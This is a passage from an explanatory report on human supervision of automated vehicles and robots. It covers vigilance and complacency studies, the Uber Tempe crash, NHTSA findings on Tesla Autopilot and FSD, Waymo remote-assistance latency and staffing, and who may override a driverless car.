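She also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it is too large to control. Her argument was mainly about process plants, where operators may have minutes to work out what is wrong, while a driver has only seconds.

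### Attention, trust and skill

Norman Mackworth measured the decline in attention in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face, one step a second, for two hours. The pointer jumped two steps twelve times in each half-hour, and they had to press a key each time. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26 per cent in the second and 28 per cent in the last. Most of the decline came early, so shortening a four-hour shift to two would not prevent it. The volunteers also had to respond far more often than someone supervising a good automated car.

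Trust can reduce checking even when a person is wide awake. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave volunteers two tasks to do by hand while automation monitored gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers were also supposed to catch any faults the automation missed. They caught about 82 per cent when the automation alternated between more and less reliable periods, but only about 33 per cent when its reliability stayed constant. When the gauges were their only task, people caught nearly all the missed faults. Trust seems to reduce checking most when something else competes for attention.

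According to the NTSB, research also shows that people detect failures less often when failures are rare. More reliable automation can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching failures, though the combination may still be safer. Suppose a car's dangerous faults become ten times rarer and the driver goes from missing 18 per cent of them to missing 67 per cent, as in the two conditions of the gauge experiment. Over a distance that used to produce 100 faults, the car now produces 10, and the number the driver misses falls from 18 to about 7.

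The evidence on skill is more mixed. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to fly by hand was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

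A medical study suggests that people's ability to notice problems can decline too when they work with AI. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the drop.

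Situation awareness can fade within a single session. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris found that people understood a navigation problem less well when a computer had been making the decisions, even though they had seen the same information.

### Does more automation make recovery worse?

Bainbridge's argument suggests that each extra piece of automation improves normal operation but makes failures harder to handle. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) tested this by pooling 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and had less to do, but they had poorer situation awareness and coped worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The losses were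 most likely when a machine went from giving people information to choosing what to do.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for this trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and didn't find it. They argue that results from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to trained crews doing complicated work. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested what happens when automation fails, which is the point in dispute.

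The laboratory results seem the better guide for cars. An ordinary driver has no crew, written procedures or regular simulator training, and so is more like a laboratory volunteer than a nuclear operator. The criticism applies more strongly to trained teams that run industrial robots.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the safety driver. Times in the table are in seconds relative to the impact.

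| Time (s) | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| about −6 | Travels at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards her phone |
| −5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian about 107 m ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| −5.2 to −2.7 | Software alternates between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| −2.6 | Software classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| −1.5 | Software classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
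| −1.2 | Software finds that it can't steer round her, and holds back braking for 1 second without an alert | Looking down |
| about −1 | Braking still held back | Looks up |
| −0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| −0.02 | Automation switches off as she takes over | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 63 km/h | |
| 0.7 | | Brakes |

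The car detected the pedestrian early but didn't predict where she was going. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it often treated her as stationary. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although safety drivers told investigators they routinely met such people.

The alert 0.2 seconds before impact was useless. The safety driver turned the wheel 0.18 seconds after it sounded, too soon to be responding to it, so she must have been reacting to what she saw when she looked up.

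The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. The lower figure allows for a bend in the road. Drivers tend not to look beyond their lane on a bend, so even an attentive driver might not have seen her until the car left the bend, 74 m from her and 3.9 seconds before impact.

That lower figure looks slightly pessimistic. It seems to subtract the full 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop, but a braking car covers less ground than one at constant speed. At the 9 m/s² deceleration that police measured there, the car would have stopped in about 22 m. A driver could therefore have braked fully as late as about 1.2 seconds before impact, or 2.7 seconds after leaving the bend. The safety driver looked up just after that point, too late to stop the car even with an instant reaction.

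Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the 39 minutes on public roads. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. The NTSB calls this a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a machine too little because it rarely fails. Trust or habit is a more likely explanation than the gradual decline that Mackworth measured, because she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and the show was already playing when the drive began.

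The NTSB gives the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause, but it also lists several decisions by Uber that contributed. Uber had made her the main protection in an emergency. It had designed the car to delay emergency braking for one second because it feared false alarms, and not to brake hard at all if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

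Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't handle competing commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so 17 out of 20 is probably optimistic.

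About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. The second person's main job was to record unusual events, but having a colleague in the next seat would have made it much harder for the driver to watch television. Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos from the inward-facing cameras. In the ten months or so to February 2018, they caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone policy, mostly by following up on reports. There is no evidence that anyone had reviewed videos of this safety driver, who had received a performance award the previous quarter.

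### How long drivers had to see the hazard

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 211 crashes in which a Tesla with Autopilot on hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, killing 14 people in total. For 109 of the crashes, the regulator could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

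| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7 |

At 110 km/h, a car covers more than 150 m in 5 seconds, so in over half of these crashes a driver who was watching should have had room to stop. But in the 135 crashes for which NHTSA could determine how the driver responded, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

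A warning would have been little help if it came when Autopilot stopped controlling the car. Fortune (2022) reported that in an earlier group of crashes, many of them with parked emergency vehicles, this happened less than a second before impact on average.

Like the factory accident records, these figures leave out successful interventions, so they don't show how often drivers are inattentive. NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate either, because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to US police.

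Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's controls on driver attention. The following April, NHTSA closed its investigation, which had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role. It then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

NHTSA's later inquiries concern Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also needs constant supervision. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. The camera-based system either did not detect that the cameras' view was impaired or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Bainbridge warned designers against this kind of hidden failure. The road may look passable to the driver, who can't tell how much the cameras are missing.

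According to Tesla's analysis, an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. The regulator, NHTSA, upgraded the inquiry in March 2026. In July it wrote to Tesla, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that drivers may not have known that the car was struggling or that they had to intervene. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage. The answers would show how much of the total override time passes before the driver knows anything is wrong.

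A separate inquiry, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million Teslas, more than 50 reports of traffic violations, and several crashes. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) mentions the inquiry and reports that a member of Congress has asked the regulator to act on misuse of both systems. He cited an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026.

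### Do experienced supervisors do better?

Robots that explore slowly give their supervisors more time than a car does. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* tested 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate knowledge and five experienced operators. Each watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once in each by setting a point for it to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened. The researchers then ran the simulation forward and compared how much of the tunnel the robot covered with how much it covered when working alone.

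| Group | When they intervened | Area covered, compared with the robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Earliest | No significant difference |
| Intermediate | Later, closer to the planned failure | More |
| Experienced | Later, closer to the planned failure | More, and the most overall |

Intervening early did not help here. Novices stepped in before the robot had clearly failed, and some made matters worse by sending it the wrong way. In one tunnel, novice and intermediate operators directed it into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty, while the experienced operators directed it away.

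In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Its planned mistake came late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. It kept moving normally, and only a few participants noticed the mistake.

Confidence was a poor guide to ability. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, intermediates 4.2 and experienced operators 6.8. A supervisor who feels sure that the robot needs help may not know how it normally behaves.

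Five experienced operators are too few to support firm conclusions. The analysis also appears to treat each person's four interventions as independent, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Participants knew they were there to intervene and waited only a short time for a reason to do so, so the study is better evidence about judgement than about attention over a long shift.

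### Stepping in when nothing is wrong

A supervisor can also intervene needlessly. If p is the probability that something is really wrong, N the cost of a needless intervention and H the harm that a necessary one would prevent, intervening is worthwhile when

p > N/(N + H)

If the harm is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, a supervisor should step in whenever the chance of danger is above 1 per cent. Most of those interventions will turn out to be needless, which makes them hard to sustain. Suppose that one in every 1,000 odd-looking moments is dangerous, and a supervisor acts on 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. The supervisor will then make about 22 needless interventions for every useful one.

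Uber programmed a one-second delay in braking to prevent needless interventions by the software. After the crash, the company removed the delay and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, though by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h.

Needless braking may do less harm than people fear. NHTSA spent four years looking into complaints that Teslas slowed suddenly with nothing ahead, then closed the inquiry in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. It added that it had not ruled out a defect.

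A driver's input can cause a crash, though the formula assumes that intervening helps. NHTSA found 55 crashes in which drivers seem to have unknowingly switched off Autopilot's steering by turning the wheel. Cruise control kept the car moving while nobody steered, and 43 of the crashes happened less than 5 seconds after the steering switched off.

A driver can also press the wrong pedal, and a car that always follows the driver's pedal input will carry out the mistake. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to investigators, the driver of a Tesla that killed a woman in her home had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

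### Driver monitoring

One remedy is to have the car monitor its driver. Older systems check whether the driver's hands are on the steering wheel by measuring small forces on it, while newer ones use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives a warning, then a stronger one, and may then slow down or switch off the assistance.

The Tesla crashes are strong evidence against using hands on the steering wheel as a sign of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's pre-recall attention requirements. According to Fortune, many had their hands on the wheel and still did nothing.

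A camera that set off an alarm when the safety driver looked away might have prevented the Tempe crash. Her last glance down began about 6 seconds before impact. An alarm after 3 seconds would have left her nearly 2 seconds to look up and start braking hard enough to stop in time. When she looked up, she took only about a second to start steering. The alarm would also have gone off earlier, because seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least 3 seconds. After the crash, Uber installed a system that alerts both the safety driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds, and put a second person back in the car.

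That calculation assumes that people respond to an alarm as its designers intend. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They set off 3,858 attention warnings over about 12,000 miles and learned to respond just quickly enough to stop the warnings from escalating. Drivers can also try to fool a camera. The member of Congress whose letter Claims Journal describes asks whether the regulator has tested Tesla's safeguards against a covered camera, sunglasses and hats. The videos of apparent sleepers suggest that some drivers still get past the safeguards, but they don't show how many.

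Drivers can watch the road and still fail to act in time, and a gaze camera would record them as attentive. In a test-track experiment, Victor and colleagues (2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*) had 76 people supervise a car that drove itself almost perfectly for about half an hour. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then failed to react to a stationary vehicle or a large rubbish bag ahead. Twenty-one drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle while looking straight at it. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, but many of those who crashed expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

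## What changes when the human is far away?

A driverless car has nobody on board to watch it, so human help comes from an office that may be on another continent. Distance delays the pictures the helper sees and the instructions the car receives, and the connection can fail. Working remotely also lets a company share a few dozen helpers among thousands of cars. When a car has stopped and needs advice, a shortage of helpers can delay that advice by minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for the link.

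### Driving and advising from a distance

A remote driver needs a good connection at all times because the car's steering and braking depend on it, whereas a remote assistant needs one only while the car sends a request and receives a reply.

Waymo's remote assistants do not continuously monitor any car, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). They respond when a car's software sends a request, and the software can use or reject their advice. The one exception is that some staff in the United States could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph (3 km/h), according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo says they have done so only in training.

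Tesla told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Markey questioned seven companies in February 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the findings that March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Nearly all the companies said their remote workers give guidance and do not drive.

Nobody watches a Waymo car continuously, so remote workers normally help only after the software has recognised a problem. Remote assistance is therefore a poor defence against sudden danger. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) hit a nine-year-old girl who had crossed quickly between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car braked by itself, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student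 Pedestrian* (2026). No remote worker was involved in the seconds before the impact. Afterwards, one in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The girl had minor injuries.

### Latency in metres

The table shows how far a car travels during the one-way latencies the companies gave Markey's office, both at Tesla's speed limit for remote driving and at an ordinary city speed.

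| Company | One-way latency (ms) | Distance at 10 mph (m) | Distance at 30 mph (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, average | 100–140 | 0.4–0.6 | 1.3–1.9 |
| Waymo, workers in the US | 150 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Nuro | 200 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Waymo, workers abroad | 250 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Motional, car to worker | 300 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Motional, worker to car | 80 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
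| May Mobility, worst case | 500 | 2.2 | 6.7 |

Average delays range from 100 to at least 300 ms. Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case. Tesla's omission matters more because its staff can drive the cars remotely.

Latency in both directions delays a remote driver's response. Suppose the driver takes one second to react over a link with 250 ms of latency each way, and the car brakes at 7 m/s². At 30 mph, the car travels 13.4 m during the reaction, 6.7 m because of the latency and 12.8 m while braking, or about 33 m in all. At 10 mph, the total is about 8 m. Removing all the latency at 30 mph would only reduce the total to 26 m, so a low speed limit protects people better than a faster link.

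The companies' figures may understate the delay on their links. Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer, and a median doesn't show how much longer. Mobile network latency varies a good deal. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) cites city driving tests on 4G networks with an average latency of about 82 ms, and US measurements as high as 358 ms.

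The companies may not have measured the same thing, either. Capturing, compressing and displaying video takes time even on a perfect network. In the simulator that Trautmannsheimer and colleagues used, 413 ms passed between a steering movement and its effect on the screen before they added any network delay. Markey's staff do not specify which of these delays each company counted.

### Where the 300 ms danger figure comes from

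Markey's staff write that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. They cite a 2019 simulator experiment by Neumeier and colleagues, in which 28 people drove several courses with 0, 150 or 300 ms of added latency. The experimenters added the latency in each direction, so in the slowest condition drivers saw the result of a steering movement more than 0.6 seconds after making it.

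The effect of added latency depended on the course. In a slalom between pylons, the typical speed fell from about 20 km/h with no added latency to 15 km/h with 300 ms, the typical maximum steering angle rose from 24° to 35°, and drivers left their lane more often. Drivers who see no response when they turn the wheel tend to turn it further, then have to turn it back when the video catches up. The experimenters found no significant difference when people parked at about 4 km/h.

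The experiment is reasonable evidence that a delay of 300 ms each way makes remote driving worse. It is weaker evidence of danger, because it measured speed, steering and lane-keeping rather than crashes. Steering in the slalom had already deteriorated at 150 ms, so 300 ms isn't a sharp threshold. Neumeier listed 300 ms as "tolerable" in a talk the same year, *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (2019), probably because that figure covers both directions together. Tesla's limit of 16 km/h is closer to the slalom speed than to the parking speed, so driving slowly doesn't alone make latency harmless.

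Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested 25 people on a longer route with a construction site, a box rolling into the road and pedestrians leaving a bus. Drivers made more steering corrections with 300 ms of added latency than with 100 ms. They also crashed 2.3 times as often, but there were so few crashes that the data fit anything from a 31 per cent fall to a more than sevenfold rise. Even the 100 ms condition had a total latency of about half a second, so the experiment can't show how people would drive with very low latency.

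The study's clearest result, that latency and poor video strain the driver's body, is hard to interpret. In its table, heart rate and the interval between heartbeats both increase, although one should fall when the other rises.

Neither experiment tested advice to a stopped car. Because the car isn't moving while it waits, latency matters only if the scene changes before the answer arrives. If a worker studies the scene for 10 seconds, using Waymo's overseas link instead of its domestic one adds about 0.2 seconds, or 2 per cent, to the exchange. Someone could still step in front of the car while it waits, and the car has to detect that without the worker's help. Markey's staff acknowledge that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

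### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the hinged signs on its side that order traffic to halt. Because the street has no central divider, Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop.

An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), also a preliminary account, gives the sequence that followed:

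1. Three vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car sent its remote assistants a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth vehicle passed the bus, this time in the lane beside the Waymo car.
4. A remote worker answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The software had correctly brought the car to a safe stop and sent a sensible question, so in this case the human override caused a traffic violation.

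Markey's staff ask whether the worker received outdated pictures over a slow link, or lacked a US driving licence. Both explanations seem unlikely. The worker was in Novi, Michigan, and was therefore using Waymo's faster link, and the half of Waymo's workforce that needs only a foreign licence works abroad. The bus also kept its stop arms out throughout the exchange, so a picture half a second old would have shown the same scene as a live one. The NTSB hasn't yet explained the mistake. The worker may have had a poor view or misread a good one, and seeing other drivers pass the bus probably made the mistake more likely.

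Waymo already knew about the problem. Austin's school district had reported several such incidents since the start of the school year, and a month earlier Waymo had notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software in 3,067 cars. A human check should have been most useful for a known hazard like this one.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can supervise the fan-out. A simple estimate is

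fan-out = N/I + 1

Here N is the average time a robot works without help, and I is the average time a person spends on each intervention, including the time needed to understand the scene. If each robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs help for one minute, one person can supervise ten robots. This is an upper limit, because it assumes the person never rests and no two robots need help at once.

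*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who supervise twelve robots while the robots learn manipulation tasks. One walks among the robots, signals when one needs a takeover and puts the objects back in place. The other takes over from a remote-control station. When a takeover begins, the robot discards the movements it had already queued, so the operator doesn't have to work against commands issued a moment earlier. These robots were there to produce training data, and their mistakes were part of the purpose, so the result doesn't show that two people could keep twelve dangerous robots safe.

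Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. Assuming each answer takes 30 seconds, one assistant can keep up with 43 cars only if each car drives for an average of at least 21 minutes between requests. The load is lower when part of the fleet is parked, but the 70 also include the team that handles crashes, which leaves fewer people for routine questions.

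Nobody outside the companies can check this estimate against real request rates, because all seven refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote workers intervene. In the letter that opened his inquiry, Markey cited an anonymous former Waymo operator who in 2021 reportedly put the number at around 30 a day, but that figure is too old and too vague to apply to today's cars. Waymo's public figures set only a loose upper limit. At two answers a minute, 70 workers could answer about 1.4 million requests a week. Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week, so its cars could need help anywhere from almost never to about three times per ride.

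On an ordinary day, a shared pool of workers keeps waits short. If requests arrive independently and keep the 70 workers busy 90 per cent of the time, standard queueing theory predicts that about 30 per cent of requests have to wait and that the average wait over all requests is just over a second. If each worker answered only a fixed group of cars, the average would be minutes, because some workers would be overloaded while others were idle.

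This advantage disappears when one event makes many cars request help at once. If 300 cars do so and each answer takes 30 seconds, the workers handle 70 cars every 30 seconds. The last 20 cars wait two minutes for a worker and another 30 seconds for an answer. The table gives the longest wait before a worker becomes free.

| Cars that request help at once | If an answer takes 10 s | If an answer takes 30 s |
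|---|---|---|
| 70 | none | none |
| 300 | 40 s | 2 min |
| 800 | 1 min 50 s | 5 min 30 s |
| 3,000 | 7 min | 21 min |

A company can therefore have excellent response times all year and still be badly short of staff on the day it needs them most.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its driverless cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes also ask a remote worker for confirmation before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, often at an intersection.

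City officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so some must have stopped more than once. Some accounts misread the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

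Repeated requests can keep a backlog going long after the first rush. After a car gets an answer, it soon reaches another dark traffic signal and may need help again. Suppose that all 70 workers served only San Francisco, that each answer took 30 seconds, and that each of 800 cars drove for two minutes between requests. The workers could give 140 answers a minute. At any moment, about 280 cars would be driving, 70 would be getting help, and 450 would be waiting more than three minutes each. The real request rate is not public, but under these assumptions more than half of the fleet would be standing still even if no car had broken down.

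The order in which workers answer requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car's request doesn't help until the car in front moves. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause far worse delays than the staff shortage alone would.

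The surge also cut off people on the street who wanted the cars moved. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), the city called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, California law has required such hotlines to connect callers to a person within 30 seconds. Waymo said that its own roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times and that emergency crews had to move a car twice. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 retrievals and says one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

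Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That is mostly right, but the software decided when a car needed confirmation, and Waymo has since changed that software. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small. They were suitable then because only a few cars might meet a dark signal on the same evening.

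At a city hearing in March 2026, an elected San Francisco supervisor criticised Waymo for relying on workers in the Philippines during an emergency. A Waymo manager replied that their location had made no difference. The manager was surely right about latency, because an extra 0.2 seconds is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes. The number of workers is a better target for criticism, and Waymo declined to say at the hearing when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

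Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. In a regional power cut, it can now send the whole fleet an instruction that lets cars cross dark intersections without contacting a remote worker. The message reaches 800 cars as quickly as one, which removes the queue. However, a human no longer checks each crossing, and a mistaken instruction would reach every car.

### When the link fails

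Waymo said that its cars in San Francisco stayed connected but its remote workers fell behind. Smith points out that a power cut could also take down the mobile network, leaving the cars without remote help.

Several companies told Markey's office that their cars seek a minimal risk condition when the connection to a remote worker is lost or too slow. The cars typically do this by pulling over to the side of the road, and they wait there until the connection is stable.

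This plan works if the link fails while the car is driving normally. It may fail if the car has already stopped because it can't find a way forward, since it may not find a way to the kerb either. Markey's staff similarly note that the plan assumes the car can reach safety without the worker's guidance. Smith wants a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4, because it still depends on a person to get it out of trouble.

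Losing the link is more dangerous under remote driving because it leaves a moving car without a driver. The car needs a timer like the one in a robot's wireless emergency stop, so that it brakes automatically when messages stop arriving. If the timer runs out after 300 ms and the car brakes at the same rate as before, it would stop within about 3 m of losing the link at 10 mph, and within about 17 m at 30 mph.

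If a remotely driven car stops as soon as it loses its link to the driver, it can end up in a bad place, such as the middle of a junction. Instead, the driver can keep marking out a clear corridor for the next few seconds of travel. If the link drops, the car follows the corridor to its end and stops there. It still has to watch for anyone who has entered the corridor since the driver last saw it.

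Other robots need different responses. Athena cuts power to its motors, the humanoid in Siemens' tests came to a balanced stand, and many drones fly back to their take-off point.

Remote workers can be overloaded when a lost connection returns. If a mobile network fails across a district, every robotaxi there may stop within seconds, and when the network recovers, they may all request help at once. With 800 cars, 70 workers and 30 seconds per answer, the last car would wait five and a half minutes for a worker after the network came back.

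## Who may give the order, and does the machine obey?

Anyone may press the emergency stop on a factory robot, and the robot stops regardless of its program. Overriding a driverless car is more complicated because it depends on who is entitled to do so, whether the car recognises that person, and whose decision prevails in a conflict. A police officer is entitled to stop traffic but has no button to stop a driverless car. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several drove into closed lanes and one tried to pass a police roadblock.

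### Who has power over a driverless car

The table compares the people who might want to override a robotaxi, using Waymo's arrangements as the example.

| Person | What they can do | How the order reaches the car | What happens in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Ask the car to pull over | Button or app | The software chooses when and where to stop |
| Remote worker | Answer a question or suggest a route | Company network | The software can reject the advice |
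| Fleet manager | Suspend service, recall cars, keep them off certain roads | Company network, to every car at once | The company prevails |
| Police officer or firefighter directing traffic | Signal the car to stop or go | The car's own sensors | The law favours the officer, but the software controls the car |
| Police officer or firefighter beside a stopped car | Get in and drive it away | Company staff give access | The person prevails once the automation is off |
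| Bystander | Stand in the way | The car's own sensors | The car waits or drives round |

Passengers have little power over the car, even though they have much at stake. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one passenger posted online in May 2026 about having "felt utterly helpless" while a Waymo drove through cones on a freeway and sped away from police. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), which summarises a CNN investigation, reports that another passenger escaped through a window after a car drove into floodwater. The same investigation found that police sometimes find passengers drunk and asleep in the back seat, which is a reason a company might not want to give them more control.

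Fleet managers have the broadest power. During the San Francisco power cut, they suspended the ride service and began parking cars or calling them back to the depot. Waymo told the state's utilities regulator that the car eventually continued by itself in over 96 per cent of the 1,593 long stoppages. But a fleet-wide instruction does not help an officer who wants one car to move two metres.

People at the scene have had trouble getting a driverless car to stop or stay put. In June 2024, a Phoenix officer turned on the patrol car's lights behind a Waymo that had been driving in an oncoming lane. The Waymo went through an intersection, reportedly on a red light, before it pulled over in a car park, according to a Verge story on TechYes. In Arizona in 2021, a Waymo stuck at an intersection started to drive away when the company's own roadside crew arrived to retrieve it, as Hawkins describes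 in *A driverless Waymo got stuck in traffic*.

### Why the car can reject advice

Remote workers are entitled to help and the car recognises them, but at Waymo the software can still reject their advice.

The main argument for letting the car reject a worker's advice is that the car has a more recent view. If a cyclist rode into a gap that a worker had just approved, a car that had to obey would hit the cyclist. Letting the car refuse also limits the harm that a tired worker or an intruder on the company's network could do. Companies may have another motive, since a worker whose orders were binding would look more like a driver, with a driver's responsibilities.

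The main argument against letting a car reject human advice is that it usually requests help because its software can't interpret the scene, and the same software is then used to evaluate the answer. In the Cruise crash, a side camera showed the trapped woman's legs, but the software never recognised them. If a person had seen them and told the car to stay put, it would make no sense to let that software overrule the instruction. The power to reject advice also doesn't help when the software doesn't detect that the advice is wrong, as when a Waymo accepted a mistaken answer about a school bus in Austin.

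There are no public figures for how often cars reject workers' advice, but a hypothetical example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose workers give 10,000 answers, of which 1 per cent are wrong, and the car rejects half of the wrong answers and 2 per cent of the right ones. It then prevents 50 mistakes and rejects 198 correct answers. If each needless rejection adds 30 seconds, the cars wait about 100 extra minutes. That delay is well worth accepting if the mistakes could cause crashes, but much less so if one of the delayed cars is blocking an ambulance.

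It therefore seems sensible to treat advice to move differently from an instruction to stop, because wrongly rejecting the advice usually only causes a delay, while wrongly rejecting the instruction could kill someone. The car should have to obey an instruction to stop unless the place is clearly dangerous, such as a railway crossing.

### Blocking the emergency services

On 8 July 2026 the US road safety regulator NHTSA wrote to driverless car developers about interference with emergency services. In its announcement, NHTSA described "a clear pattern" of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). In the letter, NHTSA called this a "functional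 insufficiency", an engineering term for a design that falls short even when nothing has broken.

NHTSA said it would schedule meetings with autonomous vehicle developers by the end of July to ask for solutions to interference with first responders, and it named no penalties. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* overstates this by presenting the end of July as a deadline for fixing the problem.

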